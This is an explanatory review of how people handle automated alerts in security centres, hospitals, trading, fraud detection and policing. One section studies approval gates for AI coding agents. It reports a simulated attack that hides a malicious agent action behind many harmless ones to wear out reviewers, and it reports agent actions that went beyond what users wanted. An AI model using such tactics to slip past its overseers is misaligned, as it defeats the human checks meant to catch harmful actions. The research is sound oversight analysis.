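Interviews show how analysts feel but not how many alerts they get. Figures for alert volume vary enormously, and many come from companies selling products that reduce alerts. The best independent measurement is in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's tools raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, each alert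 would have got between two and eleven seconds of one person's time. From 2020, software handled some of the alerts.

Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. Despite the number of alerts, the team could not have used them to detect four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

More recent figures are lower, probably because they count what remains after filtering. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but notes that other reports go well above 10,000 and that no standard benchmark exists. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre that received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025 and still had hundreds left after filtering and removing duplicates. Each serious alert took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300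 alerts would take 75 hours a day, which would require nine or ten analysts working full shifts, while many centres have between two and ten staff in total.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a test in which 12 analysts had time to examine six cases built from real alarms in their own European security operations centre. They correctly judged whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, though only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. This suggests that much of the loss in security work happens before anyone reads the alert. But the evidence is thin. Four of the six cases appear to have had innocent causes, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored about 67%.

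The usual example of an ignored security alert is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers stole customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount it, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector found the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Target's security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same because the software raises so many false alarms that they do not trust it to interrupt the business.

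People often cite Target as a case of alert overload, and it may have been one, but somebody in Bangalore examined the flag and thought it worth passing on. It is less clear whether anyone in Minneapolis opened it. Yang and colleagues describe the alerts as missed, while Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of them, which would make this a bad override. More staff would have helped if the team missed the alerts, but might have changed nothing if the team doubted them.

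### When reviewers wear out

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer's last decision of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The setting is an approval gate, which pauses a coding agent before a risky action until a person approves or rejects it. Sending an action to the person is called escalation.

The model starts with 125 actions that an agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan picked mostly hard cases and labelled 42 actions safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. The last two groups, 83 actions in all, count as dangerous. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more escalation.

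The reviewer catches a dangerous action with a probability that depends on ℓ, the action's place in the sequence of reviews. Up to a capacity C the probability is 1. After that it is

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never less than 0.2.

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, but catches only 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and half at the 50th. From the 65th review onwards, the reviewer catches 20%, because they are approving nearly everything by reflex.

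Dangerous actions can therefore get through because the guard never escalated them or because a tired reviewer approved them. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, so the fewest dangerous actions get through at some intermediate rate of escalation.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
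|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, choosing the best threshold instead of escalating everything cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity to 50 then cuts it to 22%, a larger improvement.

These results come from a simulation with no human subjects. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and every result uses the same 125 actions, which Turan alone labelled. Turan acknowledges these limits and claims only the general shape of the result, not the percentages. The simulated reviewers are also more accurate than real ones, who make mistakes even when fresh.

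The shape depends on how well the guard's scores predict danger, as well as on fatigue. An extra action placed near the front of a long queue gets a perfect review, but it moves every action behind it back one place. Because review quality falls from 100% to 20% along the queue, those small losses add up to 0.8 of a perfect review. The extra escalation is therefore worthwhile only if the action is at least 0.8 times as likely to be dangerous as the actions it pushes back. If the guard's scores were no better than random, all actions would be equally likely to be dangerous, so holding back low-scoring ones would not help, and the best policy in this model would be to escalate everything.

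The hospital studies partly fit Turan's model. Nurses responded more slowly late in a shift and after many useless alarms, but nobody measured whether their judgement got worse. The nurses still answered alarms for the deadliest conditions quickly, whereas fatigue in the model affects every action equally. Reviewers who can see which flags matter most may well do better than the model predicts.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. Turan simulates one who hides a single malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, and finds that escalating fewer routine actions delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time at either rate. *Risks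 and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, also lists oversight that saturates before people can intervene among the ways that systems of AI agents may fail.

### Raising thresholds, merging and ranking

The most direct way to shorten a queue is to raise the threshold for a flag. U.S. Bank went further and capped the number of alerts to suit its staffing. But a higher threshold can mean that the monitor never flags events whose flags would have gone unread. That clears the backlog without removing the harm, and investigators may lose a record they could have used later.

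A threshold can also apply to how long a problem lasts. In one of Drew and colleagues' units, 91% of the 6,196 alarms for a sign of poor blood supply to the heart lasted a minute or less, although the medical criterion requires the change to last at least a minute. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which ended within 30 seconds. A short delay before the alarm sounds would remove most of these. It would also delay the alarm for every real emergency, which is acceptable for a slow change in blood supply but not for a stopped heart.

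Security teams often write exclusions instead, for example to ignore scans from the company's own scanner. An exclusion is safe only while the reason for it holds. If an attacker takes over the scanner, the monitor will ignore the attacker's scans too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a broader criticism, that automated filtering, ranking and merging are "end of pipe" solutions. They process the many alerts that imprecise rules produce instead of making the rules more precise.

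Merging duplicates is probably the safest of these remedies when the duplicates share a cause. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of the same type as it tried to log in to other machines. An analyst loses nothing by seeing these as one line with a count. Merging is riskier when software groups alerts by machine or by patient, because a new problem can then go unnoticed in a familiar group. If the patient with 211 alarms an hour had also had a cardiac arrest, for example, the alarm for it could have been merged with the others.

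Software can also combine weak alerts into one stronger signal. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested this at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. However, combining alerts cannot reveal an attack that set off none, like the four that Yang and colleagues identified.

Ranking keeps every flag and changes only the order in which people read them. Many tools rank rare events above common ones. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) points out that this works badly against attackers who use a system's ordinary commands, because their actions look statistically normal and so rank low.

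In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious way to rank alarms about AI agents, which is by the monitor's own risk score. They wanted to find the false alarms first so that reviewers could clear them. Of the 510 alarms they used, 239 were false. The 104 with the lowest scores included 50 false alarms, about one more than a random 104 would have. Once an alarm had gone off, the score was almost no help in telling whether it was false, and in that situation holding back low-scoring alarms would gain nothing in Turan's model either.

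Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to do the ranking, using a small set of agent runs known to be safe. Of the first 104 alarms in its ranking, 65 were false. That is a real improvement, but a team that closed all 104 unread would have dismissed 39 genuine alarms. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, more than half of the 5% that the model ranked as most likely to be false were genuine. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review, and these errors justify that limit. About half of their test alarms were genuine, a far higher share than for the monitor in the worked example.

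A ranking becomes a filter when a team stops reading before the end of the list. Reading a random sample of the rest is a quick way to check what the team is missing. In the earlier split of the 10,089 flags into 1,000 "likely" and 9,089 "possible" ones, 30 of the possible flags are correct. If the team reads all the likely flags and a random 500 of the others, it has about an 82% chance of finding at least one of the 30. With a sample of 100, the chance is only 28%, so finding nothing in a small sample is weak evidence that the unread flags are harmless.

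## Flags that are examined and overridden

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's record. If it finds a problem, such as another drug that reacts badly with the new one, it shows a warning. The doctor usually has to cancel the order or override the warning. The software logs the choice, so overrides are easy to count.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint, covers 44 studies of alerts about drug interactions. Clinicians overrode an estimated 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are making good decisions.

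### The same override rate from good and bad decisions

Imagine two hospitals that each get 1,000 alerts and override 900 of them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that doctors act on | 100 | 70 |
| Correct alerts that doctors override | 0 | 330 |
| False alerts that doctors act on | 0 | 30 |
| False alerts that doctors override | 900 | 570 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
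| Share of overrides that are wrong | 0% | 37% |

Hospital A has a poor monitor, but its doctors judge every alert correctly. Hospital B has a better monitor, but its doctors dismiss most of the real problems it flags. If both hospitals cut the number of alerts, A would save its doctors some time, while B might lose correct alerts and still have doctors who dismiss most of the rest.

An override rate is more informative alongside the number of correct alerts. Hospital B's doctors acted on only 100 alerts, so they must have overridden at least 300 of the 400 correct ones. In general, if a share p of flags is correct and reviewers override a share r, wrong overrides make up at least p + r − 1 of all flags (or none, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and r. At Hospital A, where p is 0.1 and r is 0.9, doctors could have wrongly overridden anywhere from none to all of the 100 correct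 alerts.

Even the share of overrides that are wrong can be misleading when correct flags are rare. If a reviewer dismissed every flag in the first section's worked example, only 0.9% of those overrides would be wrong, which is better than the best result in O'Sullivan and colleagues' range.

Real alerts can be much like those in the two imaginary hospitals. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient drug orders. Clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, and about half of those overrides were appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists the results by type of alert. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share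 of overrides that were inappropriate.

| What the alert warns about or suggests | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Change for a patient with weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Change because of the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

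The first three rows have almost the same override rate, but clinicians were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat these alerts differently. It should probably prune the allergy alerts and find out why staff dismiss the kidney alerts.

If the overrides that Nanji and colleagues judged were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all the alerts. Even if every alert they accepted was correct, they acted on at most two-thirds of the correct ones. A later study by the same lead researcher, at a large teaching hospital, suggests that clinicians there also tend to override kidney alerts wrongly. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports that about 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only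 2.2% of kidney alert overrides were.

### Who decides that an override was wrong

Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, most of which they describe as using a broadly similar method. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses use published guidelines to write criteria for each type of alert, then compare the patient's chart and the clinician's stated reason with those criteria. In studies where two people rated the same cases, agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

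High agreement shows that the raters applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. Raters also judge whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it hurt anyone. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients from inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues list harm as increased in all five, so the ratings are probably related to actual harm.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend heavily on the criteria used. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices. They picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight overrides from each, 496 in total. A panel first checked whether the drugs were acceptable together. It rejected pairs that raised the risk of, for example, seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure.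 This left 338 overrides (68.2%), which the researchers called appropriate.

A pharmacist then read the charts for those 338 to see whether the prescriber had done what they said they would do. In 214 cases they had. So 68% of the overrides were appropriate if the decision only had to be defensible, and 43% if the prescriber also had to follow through.

All 78 overrides marked "Patient has already tolerated combination" and all 80 marked "Other" with no explanation passed the first stage, apparently because the panel sent them straight to the chart review. The reason a prescriber clicked could therefore affect whether an override counted as appropriate.

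Nanji and colleagues' figure for drug-interaction overrides was 12%, and they were probably judging the same set of alerts as Slight and colleagues. The two studies share researchers, cover the same three years and have the same override rate, 60.2%. Slight and colleagues' figure was more than five times as high, even though they sampled the heaviest overriders, who might be expected to do worse than average. Most of the gap must come from how the researchers chose and judged the cases, since the prescribers' behaviour was the same.

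Researchers also disagree about what counts as an override. Some doctors accept an alert, cancel the order and then enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts this as an override if it happens within 48 hours, whereas the same group's previous study relied on the log from the moment of the alert. A hospital that uses only that log would record these doctors as having accepted the alert.

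### "Will monitor"

Many systems make the prescriber choose a reason before overriding an alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into alert fatigue. Slight and colleagues checked whether the stated reasons were true.

| Reason selected | Overrides checked | What the reviewer looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | The right test, ordered in time | 36% |
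| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 60% |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on both drugs for a problem to show | 81% |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | A possible reason anywhere in the notes | 88% |

Prescribers chose "Will monitor" for 218 of the 496 overrides. The panel had rejected the drug combination in 97 of those cases. Only 43 of the other 121 led to the promised test, although the deadlines ranged from three days for one drug to 12 weeks for several others. So the combination was acceptable and the prescriber did the monitoring in about one in five of the 218 cases. Some patients may have had the test elsewhere, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, especially as prescribers could order follow-up tests from the alert screen.

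Prescribers who gave no explanation seem to have had better grounds for overriding than those who promised to monitor. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a possible reason is easier to find in the notes than a specific test ordered by a deadline. But it suggests that the reason a prescriber selects is a poor guide to the quality of the decision.

"Will monitor" is also easy to choose. It was the first option on the list, it suits almost any drug interaction, and it commits the prescriber to nothing at the time. A prescriber may click it intending to monitor and then forget, or click it because the order won't go through otherwise, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

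Other reasons can be more useful. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many reasons for overriding an alert were that it was inaccurate, which at least gives the people who maintain the monitor something to check. Some reasons deferred the problem to another party, but other users often cannot see override reasons, so a doctor who defers a problem this way may wrongly think someone else has been told about it.

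### Fatigue, judgement or a broken alert

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but few define the term. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

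Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should make people override all types of alert at similar rates. Override rates in Nanji and colleagues' data vary widely by alert type, so clinicians may instead have been choosing which alerts to dismiss, and choosing badly. If so, making interaction alerts more selective might help less than showing more clearly how severe each interaction is, and might remove some correct alerts. The argument isn't decisive, because a tired doctor can still notice what type of alert is on the screen. Even so, the best remedy may depend on why clinicians override alerts, so a hospital should find that out before choosing one.

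Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. This is better than counting overrides, but overriding a false alert can count as an appropriate response. A doctor who overrides every alert unread would therefore score better if more of the monitor's alerts were false. Hospitals could avoid this by tracking responses to correct and false alerts separately. The measure would also miss staff who were overwhelmed from the day the system was switched on, since they have no better baseline to fall from. Ray and colleagues present the proposal as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

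*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, still includes a high override rate in its definition of alert fatigue. By that standard, the doctors at Hospital A, who have made no mistakes, show signs of fatigue.

How often clinicians override an alert can depend heavily on the patient's circumstances. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them. The rate was 40% in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, with no significant trend, so there is no sign that clinicians were tiring of the alert. But the override rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, which treats conditions such as arthritis.

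The patient's history with these drugs probably explains much of that difference. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had a previous record of such a drug and about 4% when there was none. They also overrode 30% of the alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown, compared with 39% for the intermediate group. Clinicians seem to have used information about the patient, but this doesn't prove that they were right to do so, since a patient who has tolerated a drug so far could still be harmed by it later.

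Sometimes the alert itself is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the drugs a patient was taking before admission. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert goes off if a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. Overriding the alert is reasonable every time, so more rest or training would not lower the override rate.

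### 711 warnings in one box

A trader at Citigroup Global Markets made one of the best-documented overrides outside medicine with a single click. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated it. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order for $444 billion.

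The field the trader used to check the order should have shown the error. But its price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by −1 instead of by the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked right, and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and clicked the second without scrolling down to review the list.

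The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The bank's software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. The bank lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

A log of this incident would show 646 overrides, but if the trader never scrolled, nobody examined at least 628 of those warnings. An organisation that lets people dismiss flags in bulk will therefore count ignored flags as overrides, and its override rate will depend on the design of its screens as well as on people's judgement.

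These warnings came with explanations, since each line gave the limit that the order had broken. Many were for single stocks whose orders exceeded $50 million, which should have alarmed anyone trying to sell $58 million of shares in total. The soft warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the 711-line list and, because market data was missing, stated only that the total could not be found.

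In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors had already reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft limits in this system were appropriate. That November, a trader on the bank's Delta One desk, which also placed the 2022 order, closed a pop-up that turned out to concern a real software fault. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The bank lost little money that time. It put a hard limit on the total size of such orders at this desk only after the 2022 error, although its New York desk had had one since 2013.

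### Permission prompts for AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accept 93% of these prompts. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate for prompts is only loosely comparable to an override rate. Approving a prompt and overriding a flag both let the action go ahead, but a flag means that a monitor found something suspicious, while a prompt appears because the action belongs to a category that needs permission. Most prompts are for routine commands, which users are right to approve. Users may also reject a harmless command because they want the work done another way. The prompt also shows the command itself, so users who understand it can check it at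 once, unlike a reviewer who gets only a score.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97%, but also that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users automatically approved about 20% of sessions and experienced users approved a higher share.

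Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are not approving everything by reflex. They may read plans more carefully than commands. Plans may also be wrong more often, or people may have stronger opinions about what to build than about which command to run. The approval rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right without a record of which commands were dangerous.

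Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is below the 20% that Turan assumed for a completely exhausted reviewer in the simulation described in the previous section.

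This result is much closer to an override rate for correct flags than the 93% or 97% figures are, and it reflects much worse on the reviewers than a high approval rate alone would. Compared with the 3% of ordinary prompts that users reject, it suggests that people notice some danger but miss most of it. However, the two figures come from different groups, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The fall over a session may be partly due to differences between the testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

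Anthropic used the experiment to argue for auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, decides on risky actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In March, it had missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic conceded at the time that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action, but few of the testers seem to have checked that carefully.

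The experiment also roughly shows how much these testers would have added as a second check behind the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%.

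## Flags that are trusted without checking

The doctors and software testers in the previous section let actions go ahead despite a warning. People can also make the opposite mistake and act on a false flag, sometimes even when the same screen shows evidence against it.

One cause is automation bias, or accepting an automated output without the usual checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) defines the bias more strictly, as following a tool because one does not notice or consider information one has that would show the tool to be wrong. The bias can lead someone to act on a false flag (a commission error) or to rely too heavily on a silent monitor and miss a problem it did not flag (an omission error).

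An observer may be unable to tell justified trust from unjustified trust, since both can lead people to act on flags without checking them. By the earlier calculation, if a monitor's flags are right 99% of the time, checking a flag is better than acting on it at once only when the burden of checking is less than a hundredth of the harm from acting on a false flag. If the flags are right 7% of the time, checking is better whenever its burden is less than 93% of that harm.

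Evidence of bias is better when people do worse with a monitor than they would have done without one, or when they follow its wrong outputs as readily as its right ones. A mistake made by following a monitor does not prove bias. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests remedies, such as training, that don't address all the causes.

### Following a computer over accurate gauges

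Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a monitor in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press.

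The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
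| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row is good evidence of automation bias, since students without the aid missed almost none of the same events. But the aid still raised the total number of correct responses by five, because students gained about 11 where it worked and lost about six where it failed. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of the 12 events where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere.

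Students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), though this comes from only 39 students.

A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions, averaging 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 after normal training. That is still 43%, and the teaching did not reduce omission errors.

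Making people accountable may be just as hard. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried it with airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates this threshold from people's ability to tell cases apart. Participants who got AI recommendations accepted weaker evidence than those who got none, who kept a cautious threshold, though overall performance was the same. Only the people with recommendations changed their thresholds over time. An organisation that measured only accuracy would miss this change, which could matter a good deal if a needless stoppage is much worse than a missed harm, or the reverse.

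### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS compared the income that claimants reported with what their employers reported. When the two did not match, it flagged the case and then issued a finding of fraud without human intervention, according to Michigan Public (2015). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times the yearly average.

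The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It found 93% of them wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes roughly 28,000 other cases as having "some level of staff involvement". By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

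Roughly two-thirds of all the system's findings, or about 34,000 of 50,000, were wrong if the unreviewed cases turned out like the reviewed ones. People often misquote the 93% as this overall error rate. Other counts differ, but on any of these figures, most of the computer-only findings were wrong. A Maryland General Assembly document, for example, lists 40,195 computer-only findings, 85% of them wrong.

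Staff involvement was associated with far fewer errors, but this doesn't show that staff caught the other errors. The cases may have been different, and "some level" of involvement could mean anything from a proper review to posting a letter. Staff handled at least 6,872 cases that ended in a wrong finding.

The agency had built a system that acted on flags without anyone reading them. The computer-only findings are therefore not automation bias in the strict sense, which requires a reviewer to see a flag and believe it. The agency also had little reason to notice the mistakes, since claimants bore the harm and the state collected the penalties.

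Many flags had simple causes. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault in importing data often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job, this method would show them earning $400 a week throughout, including the weeks when they truthfully reported earning nothing.

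Northern Express describes a woman named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. She could have explained the difference quickly if anyone had asked. Instead, it took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the end.

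Martin had to disprove a finding without knowing the reason for it. This reversed the burden of proof, and the state could take wages and tax refunds until the claimant got the finding overturned. No named official had made the decision, so nobody had to defend it.

Delay was probably the worst obstacle. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. Only 8% of the appeals that went ahead upheld the fraud finding. People who appealed may have had stronger cases than those who did not, but the agency's own review found almost the same error rate. Claimants who managed to appeal could therefore get the mistake corrected. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), people who sued waited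 nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

American police use facial-recognition software to compare a face in a video with a database of photographs. The software returns the people who look most similar, whether or not the person in the video is among them.

Such a match led to the arrest at issue in the court case *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In October 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched for the thief's face and got a match with an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched video of the theft but had not seen it in person. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January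 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

The line-up was a poor independent check. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the line-up with the same video was likely to pick him too. Asking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have been a better check. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used nothing else. His figure was a rough guess, but it suggests that the department knew how weak a match was as evidence.

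Unlike the claimants in Michigan's fraud cases, Williams saw the pictures soon after his arrest and could point out that he was not the man in the video. But he was already in custody and had to show that the police were wrong. The state police, the contractor and the detective also shared responsibility, and each could assume that someone else had done the real checking. Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

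Cases like this come to light because police jailed the wrong person. They can't show how often officers check a match and drop it.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with a faulty monitor. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

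For a time, a fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where the records contained a different value. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared the recalculated scores with the ones workers had seen.

| What the screen showed | Share of cases workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, lower than it should have been | Almost 60% |
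| Score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Investigation required unless a supervisor agreed | 66% |
| The same requirement, shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers took some account of the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have met the supervisor rule, and afterwards 71%. But when the tool understated the risk in one of these cases, they were still about as likely to investigate. Their judgement seems to have been sound, since more than half of the investigated cases with wrongly low scores of 11–15 led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

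Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones. Even the 57% in the last row is above the 45% of all cases they investigated, so a false flag may still have had some influence. Another possible explanation is that many of these cases were only just below the threshold.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could tell when a score was faulty because they had other information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still showed the correct data. A worker might see several earlier reports about a family when the tool counted none. Workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. But they may never have realised that a score was faulty. They only needed to form their own view of the case and give the score limited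 weight.

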